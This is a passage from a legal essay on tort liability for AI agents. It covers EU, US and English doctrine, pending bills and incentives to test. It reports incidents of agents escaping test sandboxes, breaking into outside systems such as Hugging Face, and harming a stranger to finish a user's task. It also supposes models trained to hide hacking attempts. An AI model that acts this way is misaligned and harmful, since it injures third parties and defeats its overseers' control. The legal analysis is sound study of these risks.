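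A claimant could reply that everyone expects new tools to make models more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured how quickly models' cyber ability grows, and a developer that can't recall a model should allow for that growth. This trend is a good reason for caution, but it's weaker evidence against the defence because it suggests that the model will become more dangerous without showing what is wrong with it. A court that followed the German approach might still treat the trend as a known general risk.

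In the hosted version, if criminals attack the day after the researchers publish, the danger is already discoverable even though the developer has had no time to respond. Article 11(1)(e) gives no grace period. The developer would do better to argue that the model was not defective, because nobody is entitled to expect a repair overnight.

If the new ability comes from further training by an outsider, the developer can rely instead on the defence for defects that arose after release. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, so a developer whose own update gave a hosted model a dangerous new behaviour can't use it. The developer can still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the behaviour.

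### A flaw that an available test would have shown

The defence should fail if a suitable test existed and the developer did not run it. This holds even if rival companies also skipped the test, because the Court of Justice rejected industry practice as the measure. The article also does not mention cost.

Rare behaviour makes this harder to apply. If a model breaks into an outside system once in every 50,000 runs, the chance of seeing at least one break-in during n test runs is

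1 − (1 − 1/50,000)ⁿ

A test of 1,000 runs would find the behaviour only about 2% of the time, and finding it with 95% probability would take about 150,000 runs. A test that large is clearly possible, since Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, so a developer that stopped at 1,000 could not say that the behaviour was undiscoverable. If the behaviour occurred once in ten billion runs, the developer would have a serious argument that it was undiscoverable, although the model would also be less likely to count as defective.

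The argument is weaker still if the developer already has the evidence. The January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was in Anthropic's transcripts for more than six months before the company reported it. If the same behaviour later harmed a customer's neighbour, no court should accept that it was scientifically undiscoverable, because a search of existing records would have revealed it.

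A developer's best reply is that it can know how to run a test without knowing which one to run, and nobody can try every combination of tool, instruction and website. This argument is strong for a new kind of failure but weak for hacking, because the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

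### A danger known only inside a rival laboratory

Suppose one developer discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their attempts at hacking, and keeps the finding secret. A second developer uses the same method, and its model injures someone. The second developer could not have read the finding, which was less accessible than anything in the Manchurian journal of Tesauro's example, so the first developer's knowledge should not count against it.

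The second developer could still lose, because the article covers what it could have discovered as well as what it could have read. If the rival found the problem with published methods, the second developer could have done the same, and the rival's success helps to prove it. The defence has a good chance if the rival needed a secret technique or a far stronger model that only the rival had.

A claimant may never learn that the rival's report exists, and Article 9 does not require the rival to disclose it because the rival is not a party to the case. The developer could therefore win even though a competitor holds a document that contradicts its defence. A confidential report to a regulator raises the same problem.

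The defence should not cover a flaw that the developer had already found, even if nobody outside the company knew about it. The company has access to its own findings, and its discovery shows that the flaw could be discovered. A developer might argue that its private knowledge is irrelevant because the test is objective, but that would let a rule against pleading personal ignorance protect a developer that knew about the flaw.

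### Models released after the incidents of 2026

Since OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, the industry has known that agents may escape a test environment or break into outside systems to finish a task. The directive applies to models that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026, a start date set by a correction in May. Developers of those models can't plead that this behaviour was unknown.

Published evaluations also make it harder to argue that nobody would have thought to look for an ability. Once the AI Security Institute has described an exercise that a strong model can solve, other developers know that they should measure the same ability, though the results don't show whether a different model has a particular flaw.

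The defence could still apply to a behaviour that appears only when a thousand agents work together for days, or only on a task unlike anything in published tests. Incident reports also tend to explain what happened better than they explain how another company could detect it in advance.

More information may come from public authorities. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that the European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents. Every developer will have to take account of the findings if the Commission publishes them, but confidential findings will probably do little to narrow the defence for other companies.

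### Whether the defence rewards not looking

The defence mostly does not discourage ordinary testing, although critics can argue that a defence based on ignorance gives developers a reason to stay ignorant. A developer gains nothing under Article 11(1)(e) by skipping a known test, because the court asks what the test would have revealed. A developer that runs the test and finds a flaw is no worse off under the defence than one that never ran it.

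The criticism is stronger for research into new tests. A handful of companies have the most capable models, the training records and the computers needed to study them. If they don't invent a way to detect a kind of failure, or they invent one and keep it secret, there may be no accessible knowledge that a claimant could use to defeat the defence. The "objective" state of knowledge then depends largely on what the potential defendants have chosen to study and publish. With a new medicine, by contrast, universities, hospitals and regulators may find the danger even if the manufacturer does not.

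The burden of proof partly offsets this advantage. The developer has to convince a court that a search would have failed, and a lack of outside research isn't enough to prove that. It will probably need evidence from its own records. The claimant can ask for those records, and Freshfields expects disclosure orders to cover test reports and training data. If the records show that managers refused to pay for a test that staff had proposed, the developer will struggle to prove that the test could not have worked.

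Models also allow a kind of proof rarely available for other products, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the version it released. An independent expert could later test that copy with the methods available at the time. To avoid hindsight, the expert could give it to testers who don't know about the attack. The defence fails if they find the flaw with the old methods, but if they don't, the developer has much better evidence than its own assurances. A developer that has deleted the model would have to explain why, and any doubt about whether the flaw could have been found would count against it.

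It is less clear how the defence fits with the presumptions that help claimants. Mondaq's *Navigating the evolving product liability landscape* raises this question for Ireland, which may keep the defence. In a complex case, the claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely for it to be presumed, but this does not settle whether anyone could have discovered it. The technical complexity that helps the claimant establish a defect may also help the developer establish the defence, because a model too opaque for the victim to explain may have been too opaque for anyone to test properly.

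### State-of-the-art evidence in the United States

American courts treat similar arguments as evidence about the "state of the art". Depending on the state, the phrase can mean the industry's usual practice, the best technology in use or the limits of scientific knowledge. Section 2(b) of the Third Restatement covers only foreseeable risks, so the claim itself can fail if the risk could not have been foreseen. The claimant usually has the burden of proof on this point, whereas Article 11 places it on the developer.

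Some courts have been stricter. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let asbestos companies argue that the danger was unknowable when they sold their products without warnings, but two years later it confined the ruling to its facts. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning* (1991), California's Supreme Court allowed this argument against a failure-to-warn claim. The argument is much weaker in a design case under *Barker*, because jurors can judge the danger with hindsight.

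American law is thus more generous to a developer that knew of a danger but had no way to fix it. The claimant in an open-weight case may lose for lack of an alternative design. In Europe, the development risks defence would not help that developer because the danger is well known, and liability would depend on what safety the public was entitled to expect. A developer is better off in Europe if nobody could have discovered the danger but a simple filter would have stopped it. A Californian jury could hold that developer liable, while a German court would have to reject the claim if the developer proved that the danger was undiscoverable.

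## Negligence and strict liability as alternatives

A claimant can still sue the developer for negligence if the design claim fails, perhaps because nobody had distributed the model or no safer design existed. Some scholars want courts to hold developers strictly liable, arguing either that the developers' activity is abnormally dangerous or that a model resembles an employee.

### Negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main doctrine for AI developers, and notes that it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them today. Negligence law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure the people their activity foreseeably endangers, so the claimant does not have to show that a model is a product or that anyone sold it. Negligence can therefore cover harm from thefts, internal tests and free releases, which product liability tends to miss. It also covers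 a developer that gives a model that is dangerous but not defective to someone who should not have it.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes three hypothetical cases in which a developer could plausibly be liable for negligence. In the first, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the test environment. In the second, a user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal builds a worm with a model that its developer released without checking how people might misuse it. Milder versions of the first two happened in 2026, at OpenAI and in the Australian gym case.

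Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts usually treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, and that a breach of a safety statute can be conclusive. But standards for testing cyber-capable models are still emerging, so a claimant would probably need an expert to tell the jury what a careful developer does.

A judge can also end a negligence claim early by ruling that the defendant owed no duty. Courts have done this to protect ordinary commerce, holding, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. A developer that does not check its customers' identities would rely on those cases. The claimant's best answer is that some developers already check identities before allowing high-risk security work, which suggests that the danger is foreseeable and the precaution practical.

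Ramakrishnan counts this flexibility as an advantage because judges can narrow the duty where liability would drive useful services off the market and keep it broad elsewhere. But it also means that a claim by a victim of customer misuse may fail before a jury hears any evidence about the developer's safeguards.

### A malfunction rule for negligence

Proving carelessness is expensive when the industry holds the evidence and most of the expertise. Many independent experts used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, and outside testers depend on those developers for access to models. A victim may struggle to find a qualified witness who is willing to testify.

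Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that a model's plainly wrongful act should be enough to take the case to a jury, even without other evidence of carelessness. This would extend an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from the accident. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data.

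Some courts apply the old rule only if the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks control says little about whether an AI developer was careful. He prefers the version that asks whether such accidents ordinarily result from negligence by people in the defendant's position, and suggests two ways to recognise a malfunction:

- The model acted much as a person would, and its conduct would have been seriously unlawful and injurious if a person had done it.
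- The model violated a clear safety expectation held by its user or by third parties.

The milder form of the proposal allows the jury to find for the claimant, while the stronger form requires it to do so unless the developer proves that it took reasonable care.

The rule fits the internal test well, because a person who broke into Hugging Face as OpenAI's agents did would have committed a crime. In the gym case, removing a stranger from a waiting list may not be serious enough for the first definition, but it fits the second. The rule is harder to apply to customer misuse. The first definition seems to cover a model that breaks in on a customer's orders, since a human hacker who did the same would commit a crime. But even a well-guarded model will sometimes obey a clever criminal, so the act is weaker evidence of carelessness. After an open-weight attack, it may be no evidence at all, because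 the attacker could have trained the model to stop refusing.

Ramakrishnan reasons that a developer whose model does something egregious has either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger or released the model knowing of the danger. This overlooks dangers that no available test would have revealed. The milder form handles those cases better, because the developer can tell the jury what it tested and the jury is free to believe it. Neither form helps a plaintiff prove causation or recover losses that negligence law doesn't compensate.

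### Abnormally dangerous activities

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage that flying debris does, however carefully they set the charge. American courts apply this strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts gives six factors for deciding what belongs on it:

- how high the risk of harm is
- how great the harm is likely to be
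- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- whether the activity is uncommon
- whether it is inappropriate for the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The Third Restatement reduces these to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

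Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, bases his case for strict liability on developers' public statements that their models are getting better at exploiting vulnerabilities and that every safeguard is imperfect. On this reasoning, some risk to other people's systems will remain whatever the developer does. Porcaro would let victims recover the whole loss from either the company hosting the model or its user. He argues that judges and juries would then not have to decipher the latest research to decide what reasonable care requires. Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* also compares advanced AI to dynamite and argues that strict liability should apply to the development of the most advanced AI.

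The OpenAI incident doesn't fit Porcaro's argument very well, though he calls it "a perfect example". The doctrine concerns the danger that remains even with good precautions. The precautions against this intrusion were weak, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and carried on after several warnings. An agent that breaks into a stranger's system with all its normal safeguards running would be better evidence.

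He also concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to activities that threaten injuries and property damage, not data theft or financial loss. He thinks they could extend it, especially when a cyberattack has physical effects. A patient whose treatment was delayed by an attack would therefore have a better claim than a company that had to replace its credentials.

The requirement that the activity be uncommon may also become harder to meet. Ramakrishnan expects many more developers to build models with dangerous abilities, eventually making it difficult to call the activity unusual. But whether the requirement is met depends largely on how a court describes the activity. Using AI is common, but very few companies set hundreds of agents to work on hacking exercises with the usual safeguards off.

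Courts have also generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a gun case, Oregon's Supreme Court emphasised that the danger must be inherent in the activity and not come from someone's improper use. A developer that sells access to a criminal is in much the same position as the gun maker. In an internal test, however, the developer itself carries out the dangerous activity, so strict liability is most plausible there, which is also where product liability is weakest.

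Calo doubts that courts would impose strict liability on a technology they regard as useful. The Second Restatement supports this doubt more strongly because it lists value to the community as a factor, while the Third Restatement's two conditions leave it out. But under either version, judges are reluctant to add to the list of activities subject to strict liability, and they would probably consider usefulness informally even if the test didn't mention it.

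### Reservoirs and test environments

The English case of *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) is an older source of strict liability and a closer match for a model that escapes. Rylands had a reservoir dug to supply his cotton mill. The diggers came across old mine shafts, but nobody realised that these were badly filled and connected to Fletcher's mine next door. Water flooded the mine twice, and Fletcher had to close it. He won even though Rylands had not known of the connection. Under the case's rule, a person who keeps something on their land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes must normally pay for the damage when it does.

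UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) compares the reservoir with OpenAI's sandbox. In both cases, the owner kept something dangerous for its own purposes, and it escaped through a weakness the owner didn't know about. Later English decisions require that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, but not how it would happen. That would help a victim, because a developer that trains agents on hacking exercises can foresee a break-in without knowing which flaw the agents will use.

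English courts have since treated the rule as a branch of nuisance law and confined it to isolated escapes from land. Software that travels over a network doesn't leave land in any ordinary sense. According to the blog, there is a case for a new form of strict liability, but judges are unlikely to create one because most of the reported incidents could support a negligence claim and trespass to goods might cover others. No English court has yet decided whether unintentionally getting into a database counts as trespass.

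The blog suggests that OpenAI might not be liable in negligence for the first intrusion if the flaw in the sandbox wasn't reasonably evident, although later escapes would be easier to foresee. This seems generous to OpenAI. Its staff had seen agents reaching the internet in May, before the July break-in, so they had reason to distrust the sandbox even if they didn't know about this particular flaw.

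The history of *Rylands* also suggests that judges might be bolder after major disasters. Two municipal reservoirs had recently burst, killing 78 people in 1852 and 238 in 1864. In the blog's view, these disasters influenced the judges, although Rylands's own reservoir was small. No escaped model has yet caused a comparable disaster.

### The benefits a developer doesn't collect

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does while collecting only part of the benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that an exploit-writing feature earns its developer $20 million a year. It also saves $100 million for people who never pay for it, such as patients at hospitals where defenders have repaired the software. Criminals use the feature to cause $60 million in losses, even though the developer took reasonable care.

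Society gains $60 million a year from the feature, but under strict liability the developer would lose $40 million a year on it and would remove it. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer would pay no damages and keep the feature, but the victims would bear their $60 million in losses themselves.

One traditional view is that an activity should stop if it doesn't earn enough to cover the damage it causes. An English judge took this view of dangerous machines in *Powell v. Fall* (1880). It makes sense if the owner receives all the benefit, but in this example stopping would leave everyone else worse off.

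Weil suggested in earlier work that governments should subsidise useful AI and keep strict liability for the harm it causes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about a particular feature. If the government gave this developer $50 million a year regardless of what its model could do, the company would still be $40 million better off without the exploit-writing feature. Only a payment tied to that feature would give the company a financial reason to keep it, and to set the payment, officials would have to know roughly how much the feature protects people who don't pay for it.

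Another compromise would limit strict liability to especially dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which abilities qualify. Attacking critical infrastructure without human help presumably would, but the answer is less clear for finding flaws in code, whether sophisticated or simple. He argues that any sensible test would rest on the same comparison of risks and benefits that courts make openly under negligence.

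He is probably right about finding flaws, but the line between describing a flaw and breaking into a live system without its owner's permission is more workable. Strict liability for such break-ins would cost defenders little, because someone who tests only their own network injures nobody else. The objection is weaker still for escapes from internal tests. Outsiders gain nothing from a sandbox that fails to contain a model, although they may gain from the tests themselves, which strict liability would make more expensive.

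### Whether releasing a model can be negligent

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using AI agents can't eliminate the risk to third parties. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence is inadequate because it examines the precautions a defendant took during an activity, not the decision to engage in it. He writes that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" when a model does something that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because a court cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken.

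Economists make a similar point about driving. Suppose a lorry driver takes a much longer route because the scenery is nicer, and hits a pedestrian on the way. The extra miles exposed more people to danger for little benefit, but few judges would let a jury find the driver negligent just for choosing that route. A strictly liable driver would have to consider the cost of accidents when choosing a route.

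Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil about what courts can do. He argues that a decision to release a dangerous model can itself be a failure of care, and that there are precedents for treating it that way. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

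He adds that society accepts the ordinary risks of driving but has no similar custom of accepting dangerous AI releases, so judges have less reason to keep such claims from juries. He found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In *Raine*, for example, OpenAI answered that it had tested its model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. A company that claimed it could do nothing about a serious danger, and released the model anyway, would risk punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish reckless conduct.

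Ramakrishnan has the better reading of the law, but his precedents help a hacking victim less than they appear to. The rule in *Lance* concerns a drug that nobody should take, whereas a cyber-capable model has many legitimate users. A claimant who challenges the release itself has to show that the model's risks outweighed all its benefits, which is much harder than pointing to one missing safeguard. The Third Restatement also lets judges rule that the defendant owed no duty when the only complaint is that it made the product.

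The remaining disagreement is about who should pay when a release was justified but still hurt someone. In the example of the exploit-writing feature, a jury applying negligence should find that the developer was right to offer it, and the victims would get nothing. Weil's rule would compensate them, but it would also give the developer a reason to withdraw a feature that does more good than harm. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on how much of a model's benefit goes to people other than its developer.

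### Treating the model like an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Several scholars would extend this rule to AI by making users and developers liable whenever a model does something that would be a tort if a person did it.

Vicarious liability is difficult to apply to some harms caused by AI agents because it covers only acts within the scope of employment. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an employer isn't liable for an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI agent that a user sends to buy party supplies, and that starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger on the way and defrauds them. A court would have to stretch the rule considerably to hold anyone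 vicariously liable for that fraud.

In the gym case, the agent was trying to do what its user wanted, so its conduct was probably within the scope of its work. But it was working for the user, who had asked only for a place in a class and had not approved the step that hurt someone else. The developer would be vicariously liable only if a court treated the developer as the agent's second employer.

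A downloaded model does not work for its developer. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a charity that gives a young man job training and is not responsible for what he later does while working for someone else. Customer misuse raises a similar problem because the model is serving the criminal, even though it runs on the developer's computers. A model that a criminal has tricked may also have behaved as reasonably as a person would have. There would then be no wrong by the model to attribute to the developer, even if the developer had neglected to monitor the criminal's account.

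The internal test fits the agency rule best because the agents were working only for OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that the break-in served none of its purposes, since its grader would not have rewarded the break-in. But the rule depends on what the employee intended, and the agents were looking for answers to OpenAI's test. Ramakrishnan sees little difficulty in attributing such intentions to a model that can pursue goals, whether or not it is conscious.

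Vicarious liability could also give developers some reason to choose refusals over identity checks, even when the checks would prevent more crime. Training a model to refuse suspicious requests makes its behavior more reasonable, which reduces the developer's exposure to liability. With an identity check, the model would still write exploits for anyone who got through.

The theory's main advantage is that it could make developers pay for financial losses from fraud, which negligence usually doesn't cover. It is less useful in hacking cases, because under *Hamidi* even a human intruder does not commit trespass to chattels if the computer keeps working normally.

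### What legislators have proposed

Legislators could resolve many of these disputes by statute. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), the AI LEAD Act would define AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by a failure to exercise reasonable care. The reasonable care provision would apply a negligence standard under the name of product liability.

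Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This "duty of care" would let the government check on developers before anyone was hurt, whereas a tort duty matters mainly when an injured person sues.

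At a Senate subcommittee hearing on hacking by AI agents on 30 September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes a plan that Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, had announced the day before, which would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Most of the other Republicans on the panel were cautious and emphasised competition with China.

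Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair practices could already support civil claims. He said criminal law is harder to use because hacking offences can require proof of intent. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced their bill by 1 October, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives its terms. The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover two groups:

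- Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. For developers, "should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" are negligence terms, so the bill seems to set a lower threshold than the recklessness Hawley had announced, and an unusually low one for a crime.

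The bill could do more for victims than any of the tort theories, because the existing act lets them sue for the cost of responding to a break-in once their losses reach $5,000 in a year. A company in Hugging Face's position could then recover its investigation costs without arguing that data is property. But private claims against developers could still fail unless the bill removes or narrows the act's exclusion of claims for negligent software design.

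A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The White House also prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. However, experts say that existing American law may not cover agents that act on their own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). If they are right, relying on lawsuits would require new legislation too.

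In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Companies cannot claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive, so they still depend on national law.

### The theories compared

The table estimates how a claim against the developer would fare under current American law. The exceptions are the malfunction rule and vicarious liability for models, which courts would first have to adopt. Under every theory, the claimant must also prove causation and a recoverable loss.

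| Theory | Customer misuse | The user's agent | The internal test | The open-weight attack | What else the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Possible, if a safer design was feasible | Probably succeeds | Fails | Rarely succeeds | The developer distributed a defective product |
| Negligence | Possible, unless the judge finds no duty | Possible | Probably succeeds | Possible, if the release was unreasonable | The developer owed a duty and was careless |
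| Negligence with the malfunction rule | Arguable | Probably reaches a jury | Probably reaches a jury | Little help | The developer owed a duty and its model did something plainly wrongful |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Unlikely | Unlikely | Arguable, for physical harm | Unlikely | The activity is uncommon and highly dangerous even with reasonable care |
| Vicarious liability | Doubtful | Doubtful; the user is the likelier defendant | Arguable | Fails | The model committed a wrong while working for the developer |

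## Whether liability encourages testing before release

Liability can also protect people who never go to court, if the prospect of paying damages leads developers to test their models and fix the defects they find. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm its model does has a financial reason to test. That reason is weaker if the developer expects to pay for only part of the harm, and it can disappear if the test results would help a claimant.

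### When a test is worth its cost

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this incentive in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). His main result, as summarised in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), is that under strict liability a company learns as much about its risks as is best for society, and then takes the right amount of care. Because the company pays for the tests, the precautions and the accidents, its cheapest plan is also the cheapest for society.

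The figures in this example are invented. A developer has a new model that may be able to break into hospital networks. A test to find out costs $5 million. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case attacks would cause $500 million in harm. Safeguards costing $20 million would prevent all of it.

| Plan | Expected spending by the developer | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
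| Release the model as it is | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Add safeguards without testing | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Test, and add safeguards only if the model is dangerous | $7 million | $0 | $7 million |

The expected cost of testing is $7 million, which is $5 million for the test plus a 10% chance of having to spend $20 million. A developer liable for all the harm tests because this is the lowest of the three totals.

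### How negligence changes the calculation

Shavell considered several versions of the negligence rule. In some, liability depends only on the precautions a company took, while in others it also depends on whether the company investigated the risk. He concluded that the details of the rule determine whether companies learn enough about the risk.

Suppose a court judges the developer's safeguards by what the developer actually knew. If the chance of danger is 10%, a developer that has not tested must still add the safeguards, because they cost less than the $50 million of expected harm. Testing first is cheaper than adding them without testing, so the developer has a reason to test. But if the chance of danger is only 3%, the expected harm is $15 million, which is less than the safeguards cost. A developer that has not tested can reasonably leave them out, and it owes nothing if the model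 turns out to be dangerous. This version of negligence therefore gives the developer no reason to test when danger seems unlikely, even though testing would cost only $5.6 million in expectation, including any safeguards.

Courts can solve this problem by treating the failure to test as a fault. For product claims, comment m to section 2 of the Third Restatement makes sellers responsible for reasonable testing before they market a product, and treats them as knowing whatever that testing would have revealed. The developer in the 3% case would then have to explain why it did not spend $5 million to investigate a $15 million risk. The claimant would still have to prove that the missing test would have led to a safer model, which is often the hardest part of such a claim.

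A negligence rule can also encourage too much testing. Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in 1992 that companies value information too highly under this rule because taking due care frees them from all liability. If safeguards stopped only some attacks, victims would bear the remaining losses when the developer had taken due care. A test that showed the developer how to take due care would then be worth more to it than to society. This is a small concern for cyber-capable models at the moment, especially if developers publish results that others can use.

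Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence liability can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

### Developers that expect to pay for only part of the harm

In the original example, a developer that expects to pay for a fraction *f* of the harm tests only if

$7 million < *f* × $50 million

which means that *f* must be more than 14%. Actual liability could easily fall below that. In the earlier hospital example, the hospital recovered $3 million of its $15 million loss in a state where data is not property, or 20%. If only half of such victims could prove which model the attacker had used, developers would pay for 10% of these losses on average.

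A developer that expects to pay between 4% and 14% of the harm would add the safeguards if it knew that the model was dangerous, because their $20 million cost is less than its expected share of the $500 million harm. But it would not pay for the testing needed to find out. Free testing by a government body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could therefore change what this developer does even if its liability stayed the same.

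A developer with little money has a similar problem. If it has only $60 million to lose, its expected loss from releasing the model untested is 10% of that, or $6 million. Testing costs $7 million, so it takes the risk. A larger damages award would make no difference because the developer could not pay it.

Much richer companies can face this problem if the possible harm is large enough. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, a model that could cause $200 billion in damage, and a choice of three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table, calculated from his figures, show the cost of each programme plus the expected damage. The developer's column includes damage only up to the $5 billion the developer could pay.

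| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to the developer under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the basic one is the developer's cheapest choice. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives developers a better incentive because they can avoid liability by being careful. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can adopt it for $50 million and owe nothing, so it has a reason to go beyond the basic programme.

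He thinks negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but his figures don't support that. If courts required it, the developer could either spend $200 million to be safe from liability or accept an expected cost of $60 million with the basic programme, and it would choose the basic one. A stricter standard of care could therefore lead a developer in this position to take less care than a moderate standard would.

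Ramakrishnan adds that a company facing a ruinous claim may take further risks, since it has little left to lose and might earn enough to survive. A developer in that position would be tempted to shorten the tests on its next model.

### What insurers offer

Insurance could strengthen or weaken the incentive to test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle modelled a risk-averse company that does not know whether its activity is dangerous. Finding out helps the company choose the right precautions, but may also reveal that it faces high costs. If it stays ignorant, it can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle showed that the company may therefore prefer ignorance under both strict liability and negligence, even if the information is free. The result depends on risk aversion, so it probably applies better to small firms than to the largest developers.

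Insurers could also require tests. Suppose the law made the developer with $60 million insure against the full $500 million of harm. An insurer would have to charge about $50 million to cover the untested model, before adding its own costs and profit. Cover for a model that had passed the test, or had the safeguards, would cost almost nothing. Testing would then be much cheaper for the developer than insuring an untested model. This works only if the insurer can tell a good test from a bad one.

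American insurers have so far moved towards refusing cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording and is owned by the data company Verisk, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One excludes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products, and another excludes them from general liability policies, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The definition of generative AI includes models that create code, as quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for policies covering professional errors and the liability of company directors.

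It is unclear how many insurers will adopt these terms. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites an estimate that about 82% of American property and casualty policies are based on the office's forms. But in July a Verisk executive who helped write the exclusions told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were using them. A lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes expected some insurers to cover AI risks for an extra premium instead of excluding them. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that cyber or property policies may still cover some AI losses.

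The insurance exclusions may give a rich developer more reason to test, because without insurance it has to pay for any harm itself. If the developer has few assets, the exclusions leave nobody to pay the victims. The published descriptions of the exclusions don't distinguish between tested and untested models, so a developer could not avoid them by testing.

### Test reports as evidence

A company may also avoid testing because the results could help someone sue it. If the company finds a danger and the model later causes harm, a plaintiff can use the test report to help prove what the model could do and that the company knew. Ramakrishnan points out that this knowledge can expose the company to punitive damages. He cites Margaret Berger, a law professor who explained in 1997 why a company might rationally decide that testing and disclosure were against its interests.

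*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argues that liability can discourage manufacturers from testing chemicals. Someone who blames a chemical for their cancer has to produce research showing that the chemical can cause it. If nobody has done the research, the claim fails, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance". A manufacturer that does the research may supply the missing proof. Some states protect manufacturers whose testing was state of the art, but claimants can often sue elsewhere, and a manufacturer whose testing fell slightly short can lose the protection and face its own results in court. Wagner criticised Shavell for assuming that victims could get the information from another source.

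Suppose the safeguards in the original example prevent only 80% of the harm, so a dangerous model still causes $100 million in harm. Victims can prove enough to collect 20% of their losses without a test report, and all of their losses with one.

- If the developer doesn't test, it expects to pay 10% × 20% × $500 million, or $10 million.
- If it tests, it expects to pay $5 million for the test, $2 million for safeguards and $10 million in damages, or $17 million in total.

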